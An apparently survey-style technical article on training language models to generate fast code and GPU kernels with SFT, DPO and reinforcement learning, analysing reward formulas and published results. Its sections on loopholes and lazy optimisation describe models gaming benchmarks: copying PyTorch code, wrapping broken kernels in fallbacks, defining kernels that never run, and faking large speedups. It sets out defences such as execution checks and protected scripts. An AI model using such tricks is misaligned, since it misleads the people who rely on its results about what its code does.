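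LinkedIn used agents to write kernels and fit them into its models, according to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026). The company reportedly cut the GPU hours for some training jobs by 64.7%, a speedup of about 2.8 times. But LinkedIn also added torch.compile, and the summary doesn't separate the effect of torch.compile from that of the generated kernels.

In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin of the data and AI company Databricks report kernels for the language model Qwen 3.5 122B that run 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM. They don't report how much faster the whole model became. If the kernel with the 5.2-fold speedup originally took 5% of the running time, the model would run only about 4% faster.

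Newer agents work on the whole system from the start. AMD's *GEAK v4* can begin with a running copy of vLLM or SGLang, look for bottlenecks, and test its new kernels in the same system. VibeServe, from the University of Washington group SyFI (2026), writes the entire serving program for a particular model, GPU and type of request. Because it can replace every part of the program, no unchanged code limits the speedup. In six case studies, VibeServe achieved speedups of 1.69× to 6.27× over existing software in some settings, but only matched vLLM and SGLang in a common setting that their developers had already optimised heavily.

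## Training on examples of fast code

The simplest way to make a model write faster code is to train it on programs that a harness has already timed. The model can learn to imitate the fast programs through SFT, or to prefer them to slower ones through DPO.

### What the training data must contain

A speed benchmark can work with one good reference solution per task, but training data needs many correct solutions to the same task, each with a measured running time. This is because a program is only fast or slow compared with others that do the same job. Most public code exists in a single version, and arbitrary programs are hard to build, test and time automatically. So researchers have relied heavily on LeetCode and programming contests, where many people solve the same problem.

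The number of solutions per task matters a lot for DPO, which trains on pairs of solutions. Mercury has about 18 solutions per task, enough for 153 different pairs. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Mercury, later introduced the Venus dataset, with about 107 solutions per task, enough for 5,671 pairs. A larger collection is also more likely to include a very good solution.

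Timing errors can do more harm in training data than in a benchmark, because the model may learn to imitate a program that only seemed fast because it was mistimed. Le and colleagues doubted the faster solutions in Mercury's evaluation tasks. Its training tasks come from the same source, so some of their "fast" examples may be no faster than the rest. Training only on pairs with a large difference in running time reduces this risk.

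### Ten models trained on Mercury

In 2024, Du and colleagues trained ten open models on Mercury's 1,633 training tasks. The models had 1.3 to 34 billion parameters and are now long out of date. They used the fastest solution to each task for SFT and the five pairs of solutions with the largest differences in running time for DPO, although an appendix describes randomly chosen pairs instead.

For each pair, DPO tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

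$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f)} - \log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right]\right)$$

Here π(f) and π(s) are the probabilities that the model writes the fast program and the slow one, and π_ref(f) and π_ref(s) are the corresponding probabilities for a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the fast program gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the slow one.

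According to the appendix, Du and colleagues first trained the reference model to imitate the faster solutions. The experiment therefore seems to compare imitation alone with imitation followed by DPO.

The table shows the results for three of the models. The last column again divides Beyond by the share of correct answers. The overall pass rates in the published table don't match its figures for easy, medium and hard tasks, so the pass rates here are the sum of Beyond and the reported gap between the two scores. These sums agree with the paper's counts of correct answers.

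| Model | Training | Correct | Beyond | Average score of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | none | 67.0% | 48.5% | 0.72 |
| | SFT | 55.6% | 38.3% | 0.69 |
| | DPO | 72.3% | 66.5% | 0.92 |
| CodeLlama-34B | none | 57.9% | 42.4% | 0.73 |
| | SFT | 48.5% | 36.9% | 0.76 |
| | DPO | 72.0% | 63.9% | 0.89 |
| StarCoder2-7B | none | 51.3% | 40.4% | 0.79 |
| | SFT | 51.4% | 35.6% | 0.69 |
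| | DPO | 58.0% | 40.6% | 0.70 |

With DPO, DeepSeek-Coder-33B gave more correct answers, and those answers were much faster. DPO also made StarCoder2-7B correct more often, but its correct answers were slower on average. The two effects cancelled out, so its Beyond score barely changed.

Solving harder tasks can also lower this average, but StarCoder2-7B's average fell on easy, medium and hard tasks alike, so that probably doesn't explain its result. On hard tasks, the number of correct answers rose from 127 to 142, but Beyond fell from 20.3% to 17.4%. Extra correct answers can't lower Beyond, which suggests that some of the code got slower.

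The effect of DPO depended on model size. In the four models with at least 13 billion parameters, DPO raised the average score of correct answers from 0.72–0.80 to 0.84–0.92. In the six smaller models, changes ranged from −0.11 to +0.03. SFT lowered the average in seven of the ten models.

Some of the improvement in correctness had little to do with algorithms. Before training, 234 of DeepSeek-Coder-33B's 1,280 answers failed because of errors such as bad indentation or code that broke off in the middle. After DPO, 146 did. That drop of 88 is larger than the increase of 67 in correct answers. Du and colleagues attribute the drop in such errors to the models' adapting to Mercury's conventions.

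SFT also reduced these errors in DeepSeek-Coder-33B, but the number of answers that ran and gave the wrong output rose from 119 to 276. Du and colleagues suggest that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages skills a model already had. But after SFT, the model's scores rose slightly on two other tests of correctness, from 54.3% to 58.1% on HumanEval and from 73.2% to 74.8% on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. A general loss of programming skill therefore can't be the main reason for its poor results on Mercury.

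The SFT results of the two largest models may also be unreliable. Both models have exactly 272 correct answers on easy tasks and 235 on medium ones, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Du and colleagues also say that they didn't optimise the training settings extensively. Their results are evidence against this form of SFT, but different examples or settings might have worked better.

### Contest programs and a model that predicts speed

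*Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code*, by Nichols, Polasam and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment from 2024. The researchers started with 13,610 contest problems and about 4.5 million submissions in C++, Java and Python. They ran the correct submissions on a single processor core and averaged each one's running time over the problem's tests, which usually numbered between 5 and 20. They also kept incorrect submissions, without timing them, as examples of what to avoid.

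Contest code differs from ordinary software because people write it in a hurry, and the problems rarely resemble scientific computing. So the researchers added 10,000 synthetic samples. For each one, they gave Gemini Pro 1.0 a short piece of public code as inspiration and asked it for a problem, a fast solution and a slow solution. They had no running times for these programs, so some of the "fast" solutions may have been slower than the "slow" ones, or wrong.

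They trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which newer models have since surpassed, in three ways. For SFT, they gave the model a problem and trained it to reproduce one of the five fastest solutions, chosen at random. Some prompts also included a slow solution, and the model had to produce a fast one. The other two methods started from this SFT model.

One of these was RL. For contest problems, Nichols and colleagues could run the code and calculate the reward from its running time T and the median time of the human submissions:

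$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ \dfrac{T_{\text{median}}}{T} - 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \end{cases}$$

A correct program that matches the median gets 0, and one that is twice as fast gets 1. A program that takes ten times as long gets −0.9, so very slow code scores almost as low as wrong code.

The synthetic problems had no such measurements, so the researchers trained a second language model, called a reward model, to judge code by reading it. It gives a score to each program, and its training loss for a pair of programs is

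$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{fast}} - r_{\text{slow}} - \mu\right), \qquad \mu = \min\left(3,\ \frac{T_{\text{slow}}}{T_{\text{fast}}}\right)$$

The margin μ makes training push the two scores further apart when the difference in speed is larger. If the slow program takes twice as long, μ is 2. It never exceeds 3, so a few extremely slow programs can't dominate training. For synthetic pairs, which have no running times, μ is 0.

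The reward model gave the faster program the higher score in 93% of test pairs. These pairs were fairly easy to rank, because the fast program came from the five fastest and the slow one usually came from the slower half. Programs with similar running times would be harder to rank. According to the paper, the model can't predict running time, which also depends on the hardware and the input. It can only recognise features of code that tend to make programs fast.

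The third method, direct performance alignment, is a version of DPO with the same margin. Subtracting μ inside the DPO formula makes training favour the fast program more strongly when it is much faster.

Nichols and colleagues tested the models on 100 contest problems held out of training and on ParEval's 180 serial, OpenMP and MPI prompts. The RL model did best on every set, followed by the models trained with direct performance alignment and SFT, and then the original model. RL raised the expected speedup of a single answer from 0.9 to 1.6 on ParEval's serial prompts, and from 1.9 to 4.5 on its OpenMP prompts with 8 cores.

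Correctness also improved, and the averages don't show how much of the gain came from fewer wrong answers. Part of the ranking may reflect the amount of training, because the RL and direct-alignment models had all of the SFT model's training plus more. A few tasks may also dominate the averages, since an average of 1.6 is surprisingly high for a small model against ParEval's hand-optimised baselines.

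The researchers also asked the trained models to speed up 30 existing programs from PolyBench, a collection of numerical routines. The RL model's answers had an expected speedup above 1 on 26 of them. The largest expected speedup was 22.4, for a program that does three matrix multiplications. Many of the gains came from reorganised loops and better use of the processor's cache, which are also useful outside programming contests.

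When the researchers left out the synthetic samples, the RL model's code became slower on the OpenMP, MPI and PolyBench tasks, and was correct less often on every set. The synthetic samples make up only about 0.2% of the data, but they cover 10,000 problems, almost as many as the contest submissions do. Adding new problems seems to help more than adding many more solutions to the same problem.

### Why imitation may not teach speed

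SFT makes every part of the fast program more likely, including variable names and layout, which don't affect its speed. Training on the fast program alone gives no information about which part made it fast. DPO compares the fast program with a slow one. If both begin with the same lines, those lines add the same amount to both terms of the DPO formula and cancel out, so the training signal comes only from the code after the programs start to differ.

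Fast code may also be harder to write correctly, because it often uses a more intricate algorithm. A model that imitates such code without mastering the details will produce programs that run but give wrong answers. This could explain the rise in wrong outputs from DeepSeek-Coder-33B after SFT, but Du and colleagues didn't test it. *ECCO* (2024) similarly found that most of the methods it tested, which included fine-tuning, made programs moderately faster but less often correct.

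Still, SFT improved speed in the experiment by Nichols and colleagues. They had far more data than Mercury provides, and they chose from the five fastest solutions, so a single lucky timing mattered less. Some of their prompts also included a slow program, so those examples showed what had to change.

Without special training, small models often fail to make programs faster when they rewrite them. In tests reported in *FasterPy* (2025), the original programs took 16 milliseconds on average. The versions rewritten by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B took about 23 milliseconds and those by CodeLlama-7B about 20, while human-optimised versions took 3.

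Training on pairs of slow and fast programs can greatly improve the results, at least on familiar kinds of problem. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, built a benchmark of 1,244 slow C programs, each with a faster version written by hand. They kept only programs that the compiler couldn't speed up as much by itself. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train three open models on such pairs. A separate checker inspected the structure of each answer for the intended change.

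| Model | Speedup before | Speedup after | Correct with intended change, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 2.3 | 18.0 | 29% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9.7 | 15.7 | 68% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | about the same | about the same | 65% | 89% |

The speedups are geometric means over correct answers. After training, the smallest model's speedup was close to the 20.3 of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the highest speedup of the general models on the full benchmark. But the trained models' test programs were new variants of patterns from their training data, so Lu and colleagues describe the gains as improvements on familiar patterns, not as a general skill at optimisation.

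The third model made the intended change far more often after training, but its speedup stayed about the same. Lu and colleagues suggest that it had little room to improve.

### Fixed examples compared with feedback

SFT and DPO train on a fixed set of programs, so the model gets no feedback on the speed of its own code. Afterburner tested how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, with SFT, DPO and RL.

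For SFT, Du and colleagues gave the model a slower human-written program with its measurements and trained it to output a faster one, also written by a human. For DPO, they chose three solutions to the same task, gave the model the middle one, and trained it to prefer the best to the worst. For RL, the model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

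The reward combined correctness, speed or memory use, and the format of the answer. Correctness counted for much more than speed. Halving a correct program's running time added about 0.14 to the reward, while replacing the program with a wrong one lowered it by at least 0.75.

In the test, each model could revise its code over several rounds. After each round, the harness reported the program's running time and memory use, and the procedure kept the best version. The score was the average share of human solutions that a program matched or beat. Unlike Mercury's Beyond, it is a true percentile. The table gives the results after four rounds, with the last column calculated by assuming that wrong answers score 0.

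| Training | Correct | Speed score | Average score of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.3% | 26.6% | 55% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 28.5% | 55% |
| RL | 57.0% | 40.8% | 72% |

DPO's advantage over SFT came entirely from correctness, since the two models' correct answers were equally fast on average. This is similar to the results for small models on Mercury. RL improved both correctness and speed, and the model kept improving with more rounds. After ten rounds, it was correct on 61.7% of tasks and had a speed score of 45.2%, while the SFT model had barely changed.

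The RL model also made more use of the measurements. Removing them lowered its speed score after four rounds by 6.7 points, compared with 1.2 for SFT and 1.1 for DPO. Du and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches superficial patterns and DPO teaches fixed preferences, while RL teaches a model to adapt its code.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, however, because the RL model had a different start and much more training. The SFT and DPO models each made one pass through their data in each stage, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Before RL, they trained all of the model's parameters on 2,071 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, including its reasoning. The model then went through the 984 training tasks 20 times, for a total of about 315,000 answers. Some of its advantage may come from Gemini's examples or the additional computing. An SFT model trained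 on the same Gemini answers, without RL, would have helped separate these effects.

RL also made the results more extreme. After eight rounds, the model's program was faster than every human solution on 8.0% of tasks, slightly more than the 7.0% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a much stronger general model from 2025. But on another 7.3% of tasks, its program was correct but slower than every human solution, which never happened with o4-mini. The RL model failed on 38.3% of tasks, compared with 11.0% for o4-mini, which had only one attempt.

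Other work uses examples to prepare a model for RL. *PerfCoder* (2025) first fine-tunes a model on step-by-step optimisations of real programs, which also supplied 30,649 pairs of slow and fast versions. It then uses RL to train the model to propose better optimisation strategies, with measured running time as the reward. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) uses fine-tuning to make the code correct, then RL to make it fast. Researchers can therefore measure correctness before the training for speed begins and check whether that training reduces it.

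## Reinforcement learning with measured speed as the reward

Afterburner's RL stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, and much of the work on GPU kernels uses it or a variant. GRPO compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same task, so it needs no examples of good code.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

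For each task, the model writes a group of kernels and the harness gives each one a reward r. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

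Here G is the number of kernels in the group, |oᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens, and ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Since ε is typically 0.2, the clip function removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model.

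Only differences in reward within a group affect training, so a score that works well for testing can be a poor reward. Suppose the model writes sixteen correct kernels that all run at half the baseline's speed. With fast_1 as the reward, all of them score 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. If one kernel ran at 0.9 times the baseline's speed, it would also score 0, so training would not favor it over the slower ones.

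Raw speedup does give credit for such improvements, but one false measurement can distort the advantages of a whole group. Suppose fifteen legitimate kernels match the baseline and one uses a cheat like that in GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, with a measured speedup of 374. The mean is 24.3 and the standard deviation is 90.3, so the cheating kernel gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others each get −0.26.

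A false kernel that scores above fifteen equal ones always gets an advantage of +3.87 (the square root of 15), even if its speedup is only 1.01. A timing error of 1% can therefore have as much influence as a real improvement. A huge speedup does change the advantages of the other kernels when they aren't all equal. The next table shows the advantages if one of the other fifteen is twice as fast as the baseline.

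| Reward for a correct kernel | False kernel (374) | Honest kernel (2) | Other fourteen (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if faster than the baseline, otherwise 0 | +2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Speedup | +3.87 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Speedup, capped at 3 | +3.44 | +1.54 | −0.36 |
| Logarithm of speedup | +3.85 | +0.20 | −0.29 |

When the reward is raw speedup, training discourages the kernel that is genuinely twice as fast almost as strongly as the kernels that gained nothing. Capping the speedup or taking its logarithm fixes this, but the false kernel still gets at least as high a reward as any other under every formula, and only a better output check can remove it.

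### Kevin and the credit for intermediate attempts

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write CUDA kernels over several rounds of revision. It started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that newer ones have since overtaken, and used 180 KernelBench tasks for training, 90 each from Levels 1 and 2. The test set had the 20 remaining tasks from those levels and 80 that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in the style of Level 2. These 80 combined familiar kinds of operation in ways the model hadn't seen.

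A wrong kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{\text{running time of PyTorch eager}}{\text{running time of the kernel}}$$

The correctness bonus of 0.3 affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the model can either write a safe kernel that matches PyTorch's speed or attempt one that is twice as fast if it works. With a bonus of w, the attempt has a higher expected score if its chance of success is above (1 + w)/(2 + w). That is 50% without a bonus, 57% with a bonus of 0.3 and 67% with a bonus of 1. In small trials with a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on correctness and explored faster code less, and its reward levelled off and then fell. Without a bonus, the reward also levelled off. When Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding kernels just for compiling, the model wrote kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

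With one attempt per answer, training stalled after about 50 steps. Many kernels were only a small fix away from compiling but still scored 0. So the researchers let the model revise each kernel three times, using the harness's error message or measured speedup. For each task, it produced 16 separate series of four attempts. Each attempt became its own training example, with a reward that included part of the later scores in its series:

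$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{4} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, S_i$$

If four attempts score 0, 1.3, 0 and 2.3, their rewards are 0.67, 1.67, 0.92 and 2.3. The first attempt gets some credit, even though it was wrong, because better kernels followed. In one test task, a 3D convolution followed by three simple operations, the model's first kernel had a speedup of 1.06 and its second didn't compile. The third reordered the loops, and the speedup fell to 0.61. The fourth found a better order and reached 1.19, and the seventh reached 1.93 by fixing the convolution's filter size in advance, which let the compiler unroll the loops. If each attempt earned only its own score, training would discourage experiments like the third kernel, which led to the fourth.

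The researchers also tried a discount of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and rewarding only the best later score instead of the sum. The sum with a discount of 0.4 did best over eight attempts, although it was behind the others on the first.

In the main test, each model produced 16 series of eight attempts, or 128 kernels per task. The "best" columns use the best result from all 16 series, and the "average" columns show what a user could expect from one series. Tasks without a correct kernel count as a speedup of 0.

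| Model | Correct, best | Mean speedup, best | Mean speedup, average | Faster than PyTorch, best | Faster than PyTorch, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 23% | 3% |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85 | 0.35 | 43% | 16% |
| Kevin, trained with revisions | 82% | 1.10 | 0.40 | 43% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 38% | 0.78 | 0.27 | 21% | 7% |

Training clearly helped, and Kevin's mean speedup was 1.10, but it beat PyTorch on fewer than half of the tasks even with 128 tries. A single series averaged only 0.40.

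The effect of training with revisions is less certain. The model trained on single attempts solved as many tasks as Kevin and beat PyTorch on as many. Kevin reached a speedup of 1.5 on 20% of tasks and the other model on 16%, so Kevin's higher mean probably comes from larger gains on a few tasks. Kevin was ahead only when it could revise its work. When both models wrote 128 separate kernels without feedback, the model trained on single attempts scored slightly higher, at 0.70 to Kevin's 0.65.

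Longer training eventually made QwQ-32B write nonsense, but Baronio and colleagues found an early warning sign. The model always begins its reasoning with "Okay,", but after about 40 steps it started to write variants such as "Okay Amigos", which became more common about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared. Limiting the size of each update delayed the problem until about step 100. The final training run lasted 40 steps.

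### Loopholes that training finds

Before training, Baronio and colleagues repaired the KernelBench harness. They enlarged inputs that were too small for reliable timing and isolated each test so that a crash wouldn't stop the training run. They also ran the generated kernel before the PyTorch reference, so that the kernel couldn't reuse a correct answer the reference had left in memory.

The models still earned reward without writing useful kernels. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, some answers copied the PyTorch code or inherited it from the reference class. Others wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. GRPO reinforces such tricks fastest when a model can't write a working kernel. If fifteen answers in a group are wrong and score 0, a sixteenth that copies the PyTorch code gets an advantage of +3.87. Switching to the stronger QwQ-32B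 reduced the problem, but on Level 2 tasks that model often fused only the simple operations and left the convolution to PyTorch.

The researchers responded by giving a reward of 0 to any answer that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions or the Python keywords used in these tricks. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also bans sensible programs that use NVIDIA's library for a convolution and fuse the steps around it.

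Searching a program's text can't show whether the program uses its kernel. In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Triton code and found a program that defined a kernel for layer normalisation but never called it. It also skipped the real computation in PyTorch's default training mode, so it appeared very fast. Their harness, KernelGym, records which Triton kernels the GPU runs and rejects programs that run none. Without this check, training stopped improving after about 50 steps. With it, the share of hacked answers from their 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 20% to 3% on Level 2, though that share presumably counts only hacks the check can detect.

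A program could pass this check by running a kernel that has no effect on the output. *DRTriton* (Guo, Lin and Yang, 2026) catches this by replacing each kernel with an empty one, which should break any program that depends on the original.

Agents that can edit files and run commands could also tamper with the harness. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) used file permissions to protect the scripts that check and time the code. It also blocked calls to PyTorch's neural-network functions, gave the agent no web access, and left out training tasks whose outputs were constant or hardly changed with the input. However, it checked each kernel on only five random inputs, as KernelBench does, so a shortcut like GPT-5.5's ReLU could still earn the full reward.

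### A logarithm instead of raw speedup

The choice of reward formula still matters after the harness removes most false results. Guo and colleagues tested this with DRTriton, a system that translates PyTorch programs into Triton. They generated training tasks automatically by linking random operations and using a constraint solver to find compatible array sizes.

They trained with DRPO, a method that treats correctness and speed separately. It makes correct kernels more likely and wrong ones less likely, and speed only determines how the correct kernels in a group share the credit. If s is a kernel's speedup, its share is

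$$\omega_i = \frac{\exp(f(s_i)/\lambda)}{\sum_{j}\exp(f(s_j)/\lambda)}$$

where the sum covers the correct kernels and λ is a constant. A correct but slow kernel gets a small share, but never a negative one as it could under GRPO. The researchers compared five choices of the function f.

| Function f | Correct | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of s | 42.3% | 18.6% |
| s to the power 0.25 | 38.1% | 14.4% |
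| s to the power 0.5 | 30.9% | 5.2% |
| s to the power 0.75 | 30.9% | 2.1% |
| s (raw speedup) | 32.0% | 3.1% |

In the main experiments λ was 0.1. With the logarithm, doubling a kernel's speed then multiplies its share relative to the others by 1,024, whether it goes from 0.1 to 0.2 times PyTorch's speed or from 1 to 2 times. With raw speedup, the first improvement multiplies the share by only 2.7 and the second by about 22,000. Raw speedup therefore gives a weak model little reward for improving its slow kernels.

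This can't be the whole explanation, because the power 0.25 came close to the logarithm even though it also does little to distinguish slow kernels, multiplying the share by only 2.9 and 6.6 in these two cases. Changing the function also changes how strongly training favours the fastest kernel, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The experiment was also small. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first stage of training and the researchers' own single-operation tasks. The percentages fit a set of 97 tasks, which would mean 18 faster kernels with the logarithm and 3 with raw speedup. This large difference may not carry over to larger models or to GRPO.

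The full DRTriton system combines a 7-billion-parameter model with a search. The system cuts a program into pieces of up to five operations, writes a kernel for each piece, and keeps the replacement that makes the whole program fastest. It beat PyTorch eager on 92% of KernelBench's Level 2 tasks. The abstract compares this with 23% for GPT-5.2 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but neither of those models used the search. With the search, Claude reached 68% on Level 2 and beat DRTriton on Level 1, 41% to 17%.

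Using the same search before and after RL gives a fairer measure of what RL added. On the researchers' own tasks, the average speedup rose from 1.05 to 1.53, counting each failed task as a speedup of 1.

Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, also use a logarithm. For a correct program, the speed part of the reward is the base-2 logarithm of the speedup, kept between −0.5 and 4. They subtract a penalty if running times vary between runs, and add a small network's score for features of the code, such as its memory access. This score rewards code that looks fast, so a model might learn to raise it without making the code faster.

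Their reward can also rank a wrong program above a correct one. A program that fails one of five tests gets −0.4, while a correct program that runs at 0.7 times the baseline's speed gets −0.5 (before the code score and the penalty for unstable timing). To prevent this, a reward that gives partial credit for passing some tests needs to score every correct program above every wrong one.

### Lazy optimisation

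A model can also earn reward without cheating for a speedup too small to be of much use. Liu and colleagues first trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 to imitate kernels that GPT-5 had written and revised, then trained them with reinforcement learning. A correct kernel earned a reward of 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. During reinforcement learning, the share of Level 2 kernels faster than PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps.

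The researchers call the cause "lazy optimization". The model had learned to replace one easy operation and leave the rest to PyTorch. This approach is unlikely to produce an error and may give a speedup just above 1. In one program, the generated kernel did only a simple sum and took 0.014% of the GPU time. In a better program from the trained model, generated kernels took 86.15% of the GPU time.

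Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which distorts the ratio ρ in the GRPO formula. They discarded answers for which the two probabilities differed by more than about 0.1% per token on average. Training became more stable, but the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2 still levelled off at the same point.

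They then changed the reward for a correct kernel to

$$R = 1 + \min(s, 3) + P$$

where P is the share of the program's GPU time spent in generated kernels. They also removed many lazy answers from the training data. An answer with P below 0.3 was always discarded, one above 0.4 was always kept, and in between the chance of keeping it rose steadily.

P measures the share of running time spent in a model's kernels, not how much time they save. For example, a PyTorch program might take 10 milliseconds, with 8 for a convolution and 2 for simple operations.

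| Generated code | Total time | Speedup | P | Reward | Kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel for the simple operations only | 9 ms | 1.11 | 0.11 | 2.22 | never |
| Kernel for everything, slow | 12 ms | 0.83 | 1 | 2.83 | always |
| Kernel for everything, fast | 8 ms | 1.25 | 1 | 3.25 | always |

The slow kernel makes the program slower than PyTorch but gets a higher reward than the code that makes the program faster, which the filter removes from training. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term dominates because P can't exceed 1, but it doesn't dominate in this example. The reward may still usefully encourage models to attempt the hard part of a program, since the largest gains often require it. But Liu and colleagues' models tried to write convolutions in Triton, couldn't match NVIDIA's library, and went back to fusing the other operations.

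The changes appear to have worked overall. The researchers show the effect of each step only as curves, which indicate that P and the filter substantially raised the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2. On Level 2, that share rose from 5.6% at the start of RL to 20.0% in the final 8-billion-parameter model, and the share faster than PyTorch rose from 8.8% to 46.0%, though these gains also include the effects of the rest of the training. More than half of the kernels that were faster than PyTorch still had speedups below 1.2. Against torch.compile, 20.6% were faster, but only 0.8% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

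Liu and colleagues also corrected a bias in how GRPO calculates the group average. An unusually good answer raises the average it is compared with, which reduces its own advantage. In their version, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average update by a fraction 1/N for a group of N answers, or 6% for 16 answers and 50% for two. Later rounds of revision often have fewer usable answers, so the bias is larger there. Comparing each answer with the average of the others removes it. With this change, the model kept improving past about 200 steps, where ordinary GRPO had levelled off.

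### Fixed milestones in CUDA Agent

Another way to discourage small, easy gains is to require the model's code to beat torch.compile, which already does much of the simple fusion. Dai and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reserved the highest of four reward levels for code that did this.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | −1 |
| Correct, but not over 5% faster than PyTorch eager | 1 |
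| Over 5% faster than eager only | 2 |
| Over 5% faster than both eager and torch.compile | 3 |

They trained Seed1.6, a model with 230 billion parameters, on 6,000 generated tasks, after removing any that closely resembled tasks in KernelBench. They point out that CUDA-L1, an earlier system, used the same KernelBench tasks for training and testing. The model worked as an agent that could write, compile, test and profile its code for up to 150 turns.

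The training method was PPO, from which GRPO was derived. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward, and the advantage depends on how the result compares with that prediction rather than with a group of answers.

The table shows the KernelBench results when Dai and colleagues left out one part of the system at a time. For each task, they used the fastest correct kernel the agent found within 200 turns.

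| Version | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Geometric mean speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Full system | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |
| Raw speedup as the reward | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| No imitation of successful attempts before RL | 95.6% | 49.8% | 1.05 |
| No advance training of the critic | 98.6% | 50.9% | 1.00 |

Under the milestone reward, a kernel that is 6% faster than both baselines gets the same reward as one that is ten times faster. Yet training with this reward led to a higher average speedup than rewarding speedup itself. Dai and colleagues explain that raw speedup is noisy and gives more weight to tasks where large gains are easy. A model can raise its average reward by improving further on those tasks while neglecting the hard ones. With milestones, further speedup on a task adds no reward once the kernel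 beats both baselines by 5%. The advantage of milestones may be smaller with GRPO, which already rescales rewards within each task.

The last two rows show that preparation mattered at least as much as the formula. The first training attempt collapsed after 17 steps. The researchers traced this to how little CUDA code was in the model's original training data. The model gave many CUDA tokens extremely low probabilities, so tiny rounding differences caused large errors in ρ for those tokens. They fixed this by first running RL on single answers, then training the model to imitate its own successful attempts as an agent, and also training the critic on those attempts. The versions without these steps still collapsed. The table shows their last results before the collapse, so they also had less training.

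According to the paper's abstract, CUDA Agent beat torch.compile on 100%, 100% and 92% of tasks in the three levels. In the results table, the figures are 97%, 100% and 90%, which agree with the overall figure of 96.8%. In the same set-up, Gemini 3 Pro reached 69.6% overall and Claude Opus 4.5 66.4%, though newer models have replaced both.

### Rewarding speed only after correctness

*KernelZero*, from September 2026, rewards speed only once the model can usually solve the task. The model writes five kernels per task. Wrong ones score 0 and correct ones score 1. If at least half are correct, each correct kernel also gets a bonus that rises linearly with its speedup, from 0 for the slowest to 0.1 for the fastest.

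Because the bonus is so small, correctness mostly determines the advantages while any kernel in the group is wrong. If two are wrong and the others have speedups of 0.5, 1 and 2, the advantages are −1.22 for each wrong kernel and +0.73, +0.79 and +0.92 for the correct ones. Once all five are correct, only speed differs between them, and GRPO scales up those differences until the advantages are exactly the same as if raw speedup were the reward. A false result would then do just as much damage as it would with raw speedup. Timing errors could matter too, because the harness averages only three timed runs.

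In a test on 200 KernelBench tasks, a model trained without a speed bonus was correct in 74.85% of attempts and reached a speedup of 1.5 in 9.75%. A model trained with a bonus only when all five kernels in a group were correct (a threshold of more than 90%) was correct slightly less often, in 73.15% of attempts, but reached that speedup slightly more often, in 11.00%. The main evidence for setting the threshold at half is that the model trained that way produced the fastest kernels on six selected operations.

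A second model supplies the training tasks by writing new PyTorch programs. When speed doesn't count, GRPO learns nothing from a task that the kernel-writing model always solves or always fails. If it solves a fraction l of its attempts at a task, the task writer's reward is

$$1 - 2\,|l - 0.5|$$

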